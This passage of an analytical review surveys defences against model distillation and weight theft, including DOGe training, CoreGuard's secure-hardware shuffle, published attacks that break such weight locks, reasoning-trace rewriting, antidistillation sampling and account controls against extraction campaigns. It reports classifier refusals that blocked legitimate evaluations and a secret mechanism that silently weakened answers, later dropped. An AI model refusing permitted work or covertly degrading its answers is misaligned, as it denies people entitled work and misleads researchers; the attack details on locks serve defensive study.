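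The first term keeps the teacher accurate. The second rewards it for moving its probabilities away from those of a proxy, a smaller model that stands in for the extractor's student. The switch m is 1 for tokens in the working and 0 for tokens in the final answer, so training disturbs only the working.

The defence changed one 7-billion-parameter teacher's scores on four tests by between −2.4 and +1.5 points. But a small Llama student scored 9 to 21 points lower than the comparison student, and a small Gemma student 20 to 39 points lower. The 39-point drop was on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Li, Tan and colleagues call it a fivefold drop, which would leave the student at about 10%, half the score expected from guessing among five options, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

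It is unclear how much of this an extractor would have lost, because the paper describes the comparison students as distilled from the ordinary teacher in one place and as not distilled at all in a figure caption. If they were distilled, the defence may only have reduced what students gained from the teacher. If they were not, students trained on the defended text ended up worse than they would have been without that training.

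DOGe is also hard to tune. At a third of the chosen λ it gave only modest protection, and at about three times the chosen value the performance of both teacher and student fell to near zero. The defense also makes the teacher's written reasoning worse for customers who want to read it. The defended teacher typically adds expressions of doubt and redundant checks, and in one failure it mixed languages and inserted stray words before reaching the correct answer. An automatic judge rated between 19% and 31% of the samples unnatural, depending on the test.

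Where a provider hides the raw working, DOGe would mainly spoil text that the extractor never sees. It suits models that display their reasoning.

Li, Tan and colleagues did not test DOGe against an adaptive extractor, who knows or suspects the defence and changes method in response. They argue that the protection would survive if somebody obtained the weights, because it is part of the model, whereas methods such as antidistillation sampling act only while the model is choosing tokens. However, DOGe changes only the last layer, which someone with the weights could replace with modest effort.

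DOGe is therefore the only one of these methods with direct evidence of working when the customer receives only text, and that evidence comes from small models and extractors who didn't suspect a defense. MISLEADER keeps some of its effect when a classifier returns only class names. All of these methods change what an extractor can learn from the outputs, rather than making the capability itself harder to learn, as Wei and Shu want to do. An extractor with another source of good training data is unaffected.

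### Weights that need a key

Some models have to run outside the provider's data centres. A model on a phone may need to work offline, and a business may refuse to send confidential documents to an outside server. Whoever controls the device can copy the weights directly, without needing to distil the model. Encrypting the weights protects them only until the device decrypts them to run the model.

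Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the device's operating system can't read. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are examples. These areas are slow and often small, so running a whole language model inside one is impractical. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports a 112-fold slowdown. Designers therefore keep a small secret in the secure area and run the heavy arithmetic on the ordinary graphics processor, which the device's owner can inspect.

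Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CoreGuard*, use a secret shuffle. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights. Suppose the list is (2, 5, 1) and the table has a single column, (10, 1, 3). The correct result is 2 × 10 + 5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 28. Before shipping the model, the provider shuffles the column to (3, 10, 1). Anyone who runs the copied weights on the original list gets 2 × 3 + 5 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 57, which is wrong. The secure area knows the shuffle and rearranges the list to (1, 2, 5), and the result is 28 again. In matrix form, with x for the list, W for the weights and π for the shuffle,

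$$(x\pi)(\pi^{\mathsf T}W)=xW.$$

ShadowNet, an earlier scheme with the same basic idea, needs the secure area at every locked layer. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, that means 448 data transfers per token, which would take more than a second on a phone. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier scheme from an overlapping team, needs 155. CoreGuard also shuffles the columns of certain layers, so that each layer's output is already in the order the next layer requires. The secure area then has to authorise the computation only once, which takes five transfers, and it does less than 0.002% of the model's arithmetic. In the tests, accuracy stayed within half a point of the original.

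The authorisation takes place halfway through the model. If it took place at either end, a thief could retrain a single layer and use the rest. Li, Luo and colleagues argue that putting it in the middle means the thief has to restore at least half the weights.

In the test, a thief had the locked weights and a full set of training examples for the target task. The thief's version solved 53.1% of GSM8K problems when built from the unprotected Llama model, but only 6.2% when built from the locked one. That is close to the 4.1% reached by a thief who knew the model's design but had none of its weights. Across four models and four tasks, a thief with the locked weights averaged 1.17 times the accuracy of one with no weights, compared with 9.58 times for a thief with unprotected weights.

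The same CoreGuard tests show why a lock has to cover the main body of a general-purpose model. A different approach seals off only the adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on private data. This can protect what the adapters add, but in the tests a thief who took everything else did as well as one with the whole model (9.59 times). *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the communication delays of sealing off the adapters. *DistilLock* extends secure hardware to fine-tuning on the customer's device, so neither the customer's data nor the provider's weights have to be exposed.

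### How well the locks have held

A model dimension of 4,096 allows 4,096 factorial possible shuffles, so nobody will guess the right one. Researchers have broken similar locks without guessing.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) describes an attack on the TransLinkGuard design. The secure area adds random noise to hide what it is doing, and must later subtract the noise's effect. Computing that effect afresh each time is slow, so practical versions combine a few noise patterns prepared in advance, but reusing these patterns exposes what the noise is meant to hide. The attack recovered one layer's secrets from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also scaled to models with 405 billion parameters.

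Fresh noise would prevent this attack, but with it the 8-billion-parameter model took 187 seconds to produce its first token, compared with 3.6 seconds using prepared noise. CoreGuard also relies on noise whose effect the provider computes in advance or offline. Its design calls for different noise every time, so it should resist this attack if devices actually receive it, but probably not if they reuse a small stock.

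Other attacks exploit the fact that many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so a thief can compare the disguised weights with the public weights. Wang and colleagues used this comparison in *Game of Arrows* (2025) to break five lightweight schemes, and proposed a stronger one, ArrowCloak. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues then broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Their attack needed no queries or training data, and their reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

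ArrowCloak came with a mathematical argument that recovering the weights amounts to solving Learning With Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. Liu and colleagues found that the argument runs in the wrong direction. It shows only that anyone who could solve Learning With Errors could recover the weights, whereas a security proof must show that anyone who could recover the weights could also solve Learning With Errors. The main text of the CoreGuard paper argues in the same direction as ArrowCloak, so its appeal to Learning With Errors doesn't prove security either.

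A more general result followed in September. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the disguises in seven published schemes, including TransLinkGuard, LoRO and ArrowCloak, are all special cases of one formula:

$$\widetilde W=(W+S+L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

W is the true weight matrix. S changes a few scattered entries, L adds a simple pattern across the whole matrix, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. Zhou and colleagues then broke the protection this general formula describes. Using a public base model and less than 1% of the original training data, they built high-quality copies of models protected by earlier schemes. CoreGuard is not among the seven schemes, but it also locks a model by shuffling. A CoreGuard model fine-tuned from a public one may well be vulnerable to a similar attack.

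These schemes share a weakness because they all have to save computation. The secure area must undo the disguise with far less work than the multiplication it hands over, or handing it over saves nothing. Fully random noise would hide the weights, but removing its effect takes as much work as running the layer. Disguises that take little work to remove have a regular structure, which the attacks exploit.

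Zhou and colleagues add two operations that mix the weights more thoroughly, after which copies did no better on average than copies made without the weights. They tested the new version only against their existing attack and do not claim that it is secure in general. Liu and colleagues found that a more complex mask also helps ArrowCloak. At the highest setting, a rebuilt two-way classifier agreed with the original 48% of the time, which is about chance. But the mask required more storage and computation in the secure area, and the attack still recovered nearly all of the hidden shuffle.

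Recent Nvidia server chips can seal off the graphics processor itself, so the whole model can run behind hardware protection at a usable speed and does not need to be disguised. This helps a provider whose customer runs a suitable data centre, but it does not yet help with phones and most personal computers, for which CoreGuard was designed. All these schemes assume that the secure area does not leak data, but Li, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it can leak through side channels, such as the timing of its operations.

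### What an authorised user can still copy

Even a perfect lock only stops people from running the weights without permission. The owner of an approved device can still query the model as often as the hardware allows, save the replies and train a student model on them. The CoreGuard paper does not address this attack, calling distillation through legitimate queries "orthogonal to our work".

A locked model may be easier to imitate than a hosted one. CoreGuard's secure area handles only the authorisation step, and the final logits appear on the ordinary processor, where the device's owner can record all of them. The owner also doesn't need an account with a query limit, and the provider has no log of the queries. A defence of the logits, such as Fang and colleagues', would therefore have more to protect here than on a hosted service.

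## The case for restricting outputs

The provider of a hosted model decides what leaves its servers, unlike the provider of a model that runs on a customer's device. Output restriction uses that control. The argument for it is that the only data in the loss for distilling from text, −log p_S(y | x), are the prompt x and the reply y, so anything the provider keeps out of y can't affect the student's weights, however capable the teacher is.

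A provider can also change the output y without modifying the teacher. DOGe changes the teacher's weights, so a provider that wants a stronger or weaker version has to train again. A filter between the model and the customer takes effect as soon as it is switched on, and the provider can apply it to only some products or remove it if customers complain. That flexibility helps against an extractor who adapts. By the time the extractor has trained a student and found it disappointing, they have already paid for the replies, and the provider may have changed the filter again.

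The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's capability depends partly on how many outputs the extractor can get and partly on the computing power available for training. A provider can't limit an extractor's computing power, but it can make each output less useful for training. Doing so can also make the outputs less useful to paying customers.

### Withdrawing logits

Withdrawing the logits affects customers least, because few ask for them. It mainly affects developers who use them to judge how confident a model is.

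Restricting outputs also helps against attacks that recover part of the model itself. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues queried commercial language models and recovered their last layer, which produces the logits. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) describes that result as blurring the line between imitating a model and extracting part of it.

Withholding the logits still leaves the text available, and Chi and colleagues' student model needed only the text. A provider that wants to protect more than the logits has to change the text.

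### Taking away the working

Jiang compared nine defences under the same conditions. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It answered 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming problems and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang stored the answers, applied each defence to the same stored set, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of a smaller student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each result. Differences between the students therefore don't come from chance variation in the teacher's answers.

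Three of the defences had another model paraphrase the answers, lightly, moderately or heavily. Three replaced some of the answers with plausible wrong ones that the teacher was told to write. Two cut answers off at a fixed length. The last defence removed the working and left only the final answer or the bare code. The tests were MATH-500, HumanEval+ (164 short Python problems) and MT-Bench, in which a model scores each of 80 conversations out of ten. The last column shows how much of its own mathematics score the teacher lost when the defence altered its answers.

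| Defence | Student: mathematics | Student: code | Student: chat | Teacher's loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | about 0 |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 0 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 4% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 13% |
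| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 4% |

Removing the working cut the student's mathematics score by more than half. None of the other 26 student scores under a defence moved far from the undefended student's. With the working removed, the student's code score rose by only four problems out of 164, which is probably noise.

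Jiang's explanation is that code contains its own reasoning. A function that finds greatest common divisors by repeated division gives the whole procedure, while an answer such as "21" gives only the result. The student was also a capable model before distillation, so some of its coding skill probably did not come from the teacher, and no defence could have removed that part.

The fall in mathematics overstates what an extractor would lose. According to Jiang, the student trained on answers alone did substantially worse than the same model before any distillation, apparently because it had learned to skip steps. An extractor who tested that student would discard the data and return to the original model, losing only the money spent and whatever improvement good data would have brought.

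Jiang reports that removing the working cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, and concludes that the defence hurts customers as much as extractors. The drop is strange because in this set-up the teacher writes its full answer before the defence deletes the working, so a correct answer should stay correct. The deletion step may have lost or garbled many final answers. If so, the student trained on damaged data, and missing reasoning doesn't explain all of the fall in its score.

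Commercial providers probably avoid that drawback, because their models reason in full before the software hides the trace. But Jiang ran the teacher with its long reasoning mode switched off, which also removed the explanation that a customer would normally read. Someone who distils a commercial model with a hidden trace still gets that explanation, which puts them closer to the position of Jiang's undefended student.

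Jiang's naive extractor sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. A more careful extractor should do at least as well, so these results are an upper limit on the protection. The teacher and student were also from the same model family, which may make distillation easier.

### Anthropic's test of summaries

Anthropic has tested a milder restriction on its own traffic. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which deals with distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the extractor collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and a model trained on them shows a real improvement at agentic tasks in coding, offensive cybersecurity or biology. In agentic tasks, the model works through many steps with tools, such as searching files or running programs.

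This definition is sensible because it covers what the student model gains as well as what leaks. An extractor has failed if it collects a million transcripts that don't improve the student. The volume is also realistic, since Jiang's student models trained on 10,000 answers.

Anthropic uses two defences. The first is the reasoning summary, its default since Claude Opus 4. The second covers text the model writes between tool calls, which Anthropic calls connector text. For example, a model repairing a program might run the tests, write a paragraph about why the date format probably caused the failure, and then open the file that reads dates. The paragraph isn't part of the hidden trace, but it explains a decision in much the same way. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, now replaces every such passage of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase.

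Anthropic measured the effect by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its production service. The defences clearly reduced how much these models improved at agentic coding and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed. The blog post gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement remained.

The tasks differ, which may explain why the coding result seems to contradict Jiang's. A HumanEval+ problem requires one short function, and the finished function shows how to solve it. In a long repair job, much of the skill is in deciding which file to open, what to test and when to give up on an idea. A good deal of that appears in the text between tool calls, and very little in the final code. Biology may be less sensitive because a student model can pick up facts from the answers, though that is a guess.

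Anthropic admits that a bug weakened the rewriting of connector text on one of its services for a few days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, and that the defences covered only that model at the report's cut-off date. The second limit presumably applies to connector text, since summaries of the reasoning are much older. Anthropic also calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

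By October, Anthropic had reported early evidence that newer methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports an equivalent 10- to 100-fold reduction for reasoning tokens and attributes it to limits on access to Claude's reasoning.

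This is a large reduction, but the figure measures only volume. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes extraction that ran to billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. If a campaign on this scale would have collected two million useful transcripts, a 99% cut would still leave 20,000, twice Anthropic's threshold. To find out whether those 20,000 would make a student much better, Anthropic would need to repeat the August test on what the extractors still get. The company also can't count transcripts taken by extractors it hasn't noticed.

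OpenAI also protects the exact wording of its models' reasoning, particularly for cybersecurity reasons. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, presents this as one layer of defence alongside investigating coordinated campaigns. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully protect it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from early July, tried to obtain the hidden reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking any encryption.

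### Rewriting the trace

A summary discards most of the reasoning trace. Some researchers would rather show customers nearly all of it, in a form that people can follow but that trains student models poorly.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, call their method PART. It begins with a fact about training. If p is the student's probability for each token at some position and y is the token that the teacher wrote there, the squared size of the training signal, measured at the logits, is

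$$\big\|\nabla_z\,\ell\,\big\|^2=\sum_i p_i^2+1-2p_y .$$

Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% to a vocabulary of three tokens. The sum of their squares is 0.815. If the teacher wrote the likely token, the result is 0.815 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.015. If the teacher wrote one of the unlikely tokens, the result is 0.815 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.715, which is 114 times as large, so the student learns mostly from tokens that surprise it.

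Ding and colleagues found that many of the hard-to-predict tokens in reasoning traces are self-talk, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". PART deletes these words, which carry little information for a human reader but remain hard for student models to predict throughout training.

PART also moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. A trace about 1071 and 462 might compute 1071 − 2 × 462 and then state that the remainder is 147. After the change, it states that the first remainder is 147 and then gives the subtraction. A person can follow either version, and mathematicians routinely state a lemma before its proof. But the student model now has to predict "147" before any of the arithmetic appears, which a model that writes one token at a time often can't do.

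A model with 1.5 billion parameters does the rewriting. It adds less than 1% to the parameters and about 4% to the computation of a large reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1. Students trained on the rewritten traces did worse in mathematics, programming and science. A 32-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.17% to 46.88%, a drop of about two of the competition's thirty problems. PART makes distillation less efficient but falls far short of preventing it, since an extractor would probably still find that student useful.

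Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, report much larger effects. They ask a second language model to rewrite each trace so that it keeps the right answer and reads coherently but is bad to train on. They also automate the search for a good instruction. One model proposes candidate instructions, and the researchers score each candidate p by training a set of n proxy students:

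$$f(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\mathrm{clean}})-\mathrm{Acc}(S_{p})\big].$$

Each term is the drop in a proxy student's accuracy when it trains on the rewritten traces instead of the original ones. If one proxy falls from 70% to 20% and another from 60% to 30%, the instruction scores 40 points, the average of the two drops. The proposing model receives the earlier scores and generates new wordings.

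The best instruction brought students' accuracy below 20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, and cut it by up to 61.3% compared with the original traces. Stronger students lost more accuracy. Methods that altered the traces by direct mathematical optimisation reduced accuracy less and needed more computation.

Jiang's heavy paraphrase did not harm the student, and even left it slightly better at mathematics. Jiang suggested that any rewriting that keeps an answer's meaning and correctness will also keep its value for training, but stressed that this was an observation, not a proof. Ma and colleagues' result is evidence against this as a general rule. Jiang asked the paraphraser only for different wording, while Ma and colleagues asked for text that would harm a student and kept the rewriting instructions that did the most harm. Their traces may also lose more of the meaning than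 a check of the final answer reveals.

In tests, two extractors adapted to the rewriting. One paraphrased the traces again before training, and the other gave more weight to the steps that seemed most informative. Both produced worse students than an extractor who trained on the rewritten text as it was.

The teacher in this experiment had 7 billion parameters, while the model that rewrote its traces, gpt-oss-120b, has about 120 billion. The rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the larger model corrected the teacher's mistakes. A provider protecting its best model has no better one to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect this gain, and a weaker rewriter might introduce errors. An extractor in this experiment would also have done better to distil gpt-oss-120b instead of the teacher, since its weights and reasoning are openly available.

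The defence is also hard to keep secret. If a student fails four out of five school mathematics problems, its trainer can tell that something is wrong with the data, and the three American agencies report that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect countermeasures. Even after detecting the defence, the extractor would still have to find clean data elsewhere. Ma and colleagues studied mainly students that learn by fine-tuning, so it is still an open question how much performance an extractor could recover with RL afterwards.

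### Altering the choice of tokens

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, acts while the teacher generates its output, not afterwards as rewriting does. At each position, it steers the teacher towards tokens that are plausible under the teacher's own distribution but would harm a student trained on them.

The provider needs an estimate of the harm, so it uses a proxy student with weights φ and a loss ℓ that measures how badly this student does on some set of problems. If the student trained on a token v after the text so far, c, its weights would move slightly in the direction that makes v more likely. To first order, its loss would then change in proportion to

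$$\nabla\ell(\phi)\cdot\nabla\log p_\phi(v\mid c).$$

A positive value means that learning this token makes the student worse. Computing a separate gradient for each of 100,000 possible tokens would take far too long, but there is a short cut. The same product is the rate at which the log-probability of v changes when the weights move in the direction g = ∇ℓ(φ), in which the student's performance gets worse. The provider can therefore compute g once in advance, keep a second copy of the proxy that it has moved a small distance ε in that direction, and compare the two copies:

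$$h(v)=\frac{\log p_{\phi+\varepsilon g}(v\mid c)-\log p_\phi(v\mid c)}{\varepsilon}.$$

A token gets a high harm score if a slightly worse student would be more likely to write it. The sampling rule adds this score to the teacher's own log-probability:

$$q(v)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v\mid c)+\lambda\,h(v)\Big).$$

Here τ is the temperature, a standard setting that controls how varied the text is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the teacher generates text as usual.

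Suppose the teacher has finished a line of working and is about to begin the next. It has three harmless ways to start and a very small chance of writing a wrong number. With τ at 1 and invented harm scores, the probabilities are as follows.

| Next token | Harm score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | −1 | 50% | 26.3% | 0.01% |
| "Thus" | 0 | 30% | 26.1% | 0.1% |
| "Now" | 2 | 19.9% | 47.0% | 33.0% |
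| A wrong number | 4 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 66.9% |

At the moderate setting, the teacher outputs "Now" more often and almost never makes the mistake. At the strong setting, it makes the mistake two times out of three. The method needs enough positions where the teacher has several acceptable tokens, and a value of λ that exploits those positions without causing mistakes at the others.

Ma and colleagues report that this method offers a better trade-off than raising the temperature, but they found that settings strong enough to hinder distillation often produce unnatural or incoherent text. In their comparison, it harmed student models less than their own rewriting approach did and left the teacher less accurate than rewriting did. A provider can change this method's strength from one request to the next, which DOGe does not allow. The provider could keep λ at zero for everyone except suspected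 extractors, if it could identify them.

Antidistillation sampling can in principle work on the final answer as well as the trace. That would matter for short programming tasks, where Jiang's student model learned just as well without any explanation. But a program leaves less freedom in the choice of tokens than prose does, and an odd token may stop the customer's program from running.

### Refusing whole subjects

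The most severe restriction is to return no output from the strongest model on some subjects, so that an extractor can't collect examples of the model's skill in them.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added separate classifier models to check requests for signs of misuse. According to the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, if a request concerns cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is notified. ai.rud.is points out that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. The public model therefore has the same hacking ability as Mythos 5, and only the output restriction keeps customers from seeing it.

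Anthropic introduced these limits mainly to prevent misuse, but they also limit what a student model can learn. When the classifiers catch a request on a restricted subject, the extractor learns from Opus 4.8's answer. However, restricted subjects overlap with permitted ones. Finding a security flaw takes much of the same ability as fixing an ordinary bug, and no provider could refuse to fix bugs.

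The classifiers also restrict legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, an older model. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 took over every time. A biologist asking a harmless question can trigger the same restrictions as someone trying to extract the model's capabilities.

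Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on requests about developing frontier language models. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model would become less effective at such requests, with no notice to the user and no fallback to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that secretly weakened answers could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback (WinBuzzer, 2026). WinBuzzer describes the hidden measure as a defence against distillation, but in the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic lists distillation attempts among the cases it handles openly.

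### What honest customers lose

Most customers want an answer and will not read 20,000 tokens of reasoning, so replacing the reasoning with a summary mainly hurts those who need to check the answer or learn from it. For example, a developer whose agent has deleted the wrong file wants to see the model's reasoning just before the deletion, and a summary written by a smaller model may omit the sentence that explains it.

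Ding and colleagues tried to measure how much a summary discards. They cut original traces into fragments and searched for close matches in the altered versions. At one fairly strict setting, 91% of the fragments had a match in PART's version, compared with 18% in a summary. They also asked 31 people to compare pairs of traces. Most judged PART's version about as informative as the original, and they clearly preferred it to the summary.

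These figures show that summaries leave out most of the wording, as expected. They don't show how much of the omitted wording readers needed, and the participants judged only which version seemed more informative. A better study would plant a mistake in the reasoning and test whether readers of each version could find it.

Ma and colleagues' results show a different drawback of rewriting. When the rewriting model corrects the teacher's mistakes, the trace no longer records how the teacher reached its answer. An auditor who relied on it would be checking an argument that the teacher never made. A text misleading enough to ruin a student model may also fail a person trying to learn mathematics from it. A summary is at least labelled as one, so the reader knows that something is missing.

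On this evidence, summaries are the better choice for a provider that has to treat all its customers alike. They keep the answers intact and don't pass off altered reasoning as the original, and Anthropic's test suggests they reduce what student models gain from long tasks. A provider could give auditors and developers the full trace, but only if it can verify who they are and keep extractors out of the group.

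## The case for controlling access

A provider that verifies its customers could go further and refuse to serve extractors. The case for such access control is that an extractor needs thousands or millions of replies, often from accounts it has no right to hold, while most customers need far fewer. Measures that make replies difficult to collect in bulk should therefore hinder extractors much more than customers. Access control also lets customers keep the model's full answers, which output restriction may not.

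### What each measure does to the price

An extractor who isn't allowed an account has to get one under a false identity, and loses it when the provider catches on. Suppose an account costs c to set up, makes r exchanges a day (an exchange is one request and its reply) and lasts d days, and the provider charges p per exchange. Each exchange then costs the extractor

$$k=p+\frac{c}{r\,d}.$$

In a hypothetical case, a false account costs $20, makes 860 exchanges a day and lasts ten days, so account setup adds about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each exchange. If the provider caps every account at 200 exchanges a day, catches false accounts after two days, and requires proof of identity that raises the price of a convincing false account to $200, the added cost rises to 50 cents per exchange, about 215 times as much. The cap alone would multiply it by 4.3, the faster ban by 5 and the identity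 check by 10. Because these effects multiply, the measures are much stronger together than apart. For 150 million exchanges, the cost of accounts would rise from about $350,000 to $75 million. An honest customer would need to show a document only once for an account they keep for years.

Regional limits force some extractors to use false accounts. For national security reasons, Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's replies has to go through a proxy service, which holds accounts elsewhere and passes requests along.

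Identity checks raise c. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had exploited most to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, adds that its systems can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran, and that Anthropic bans accounts that fail. These checks do little against stolen API keys, the passwords that connect a customer's software to the model, because the account belongs to a real customer who may already have passed.

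Rate limits lower r. They matter most for flat-fee monthly subscriptions, where each extra exchange costs the subscriber nothing. According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers.

Bans lower d, but a proxy service can replace a banned account with a new one. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against those accounts together.

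Restricted release is the most drastic measure. The provider offers a model only to organisations it has approved, so an extractor has to gain approval or misuse an approved organisation's access. If there are few customers, the provider can also look closely at what each one does.

Extractors need repeated access to a provider's models, which gives the provider repeated chances to stop them. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese laboratory MiniMax, the operators redirected nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as providers get better at detecting and blocking distillation.

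### The campaigns so far

In February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

In its September report, Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. That is more than nine times the February total for all three laboratories. Anthropic also attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Part of the increase may come from better detection, but the tighter checks of February didn't stop large campaigns.

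Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. With a cap of 200 exchanges a day per account, the operators would have needed about 15,000 accounts to match that. The first of their two main pools held nearly 5,000. But 15,000 is attainable, since one proxy network that Anthropic described in February was running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

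A cap at that level might not have affected the campaigns most of the time. In a June 10 letter to the Senate, seen by Reuters, Anthropic counted 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts from April 22 to June 5. This period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two totals can't be added. The averages below are the reported exchanges divided by the number of accounts and days.

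| Campaign | Days | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Alibaba, in the June letter | 45 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 10 | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |

Zhipu is known outside China as Z.ai, and Xiaomi is best known for its phones. The averages understate how busy the accounts were, because an account that Anthropic banned in its first week counts as idle for the rest of the period. Even so, the accounts in the June letter made about 1,150 exchanges each, so an account would have averaged more than 200 a day only if it made them all in fewer than six days. An extractor with enough accounts can stay under almost any limit a provider could set for ordinary customers.

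A tight cap would also restrict some of those customers. A developer whose programming agent calls the model every 30 seconds may be one of the provider's best customers, but that agent makes 960 exchanges in an eight-hour day, more than Alibaba's accounts averaged at their peak.

Bans had a limited effect too. When Anthropic banned the first pool of Alibaba accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Sharing a proxy network lets several extractors split its costs. The network that Anthropic described in February also mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to spot.

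None of this shows how many more exchanges the operators would have collected without the bans. Anthropic doesn't say how long an account typically survived or what a replacement cost, the two figures needed to tell whether access is becoming more expensive. Some extractors also buy or relay other people's conversations with the model, so limits on their own accounts restrict only part of what they obtain.

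### How much volume an extractor needs

The argument from volume is weaker if far fewer replies are enough. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can significantly improve a student with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Its August threshold of roughly 10,000 transcripts also suggests that a smaller number could be enough.

If a transcript of a long programming task contains 50 exchanges, 10,000 transcripts contain 500,000, which Alibaba's operators could have collected in four hours at their peak rate. Even with all three restrictions from the invented example in place, the accounts needed to collect that many would cost $250,000. This would stop most university groups and many small companies, but it is a modest expense for a company training a leading model. Access control therefore works best against poorer extractors and against the very largest collections,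 but a rich laboratory can still afford a collection large enough to be useful.

Poorer extractors do exist. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes frequent extraction attempts on Google's models by private companies and researchers all over the world. Regional limits don't help against an extractor in a country where the provider does business.

Google identified a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce the reasoning ability of Gemini, its main model, in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It doesn't say how many prompts had already received answers, so its success is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

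### Models withheld from general release

The best evidence for restricted release is one sentence in Anthropic's September report. All the attacks in the report targeted models on general sale, and the company has not observed any attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers has access to Mythos 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at its launch in June.

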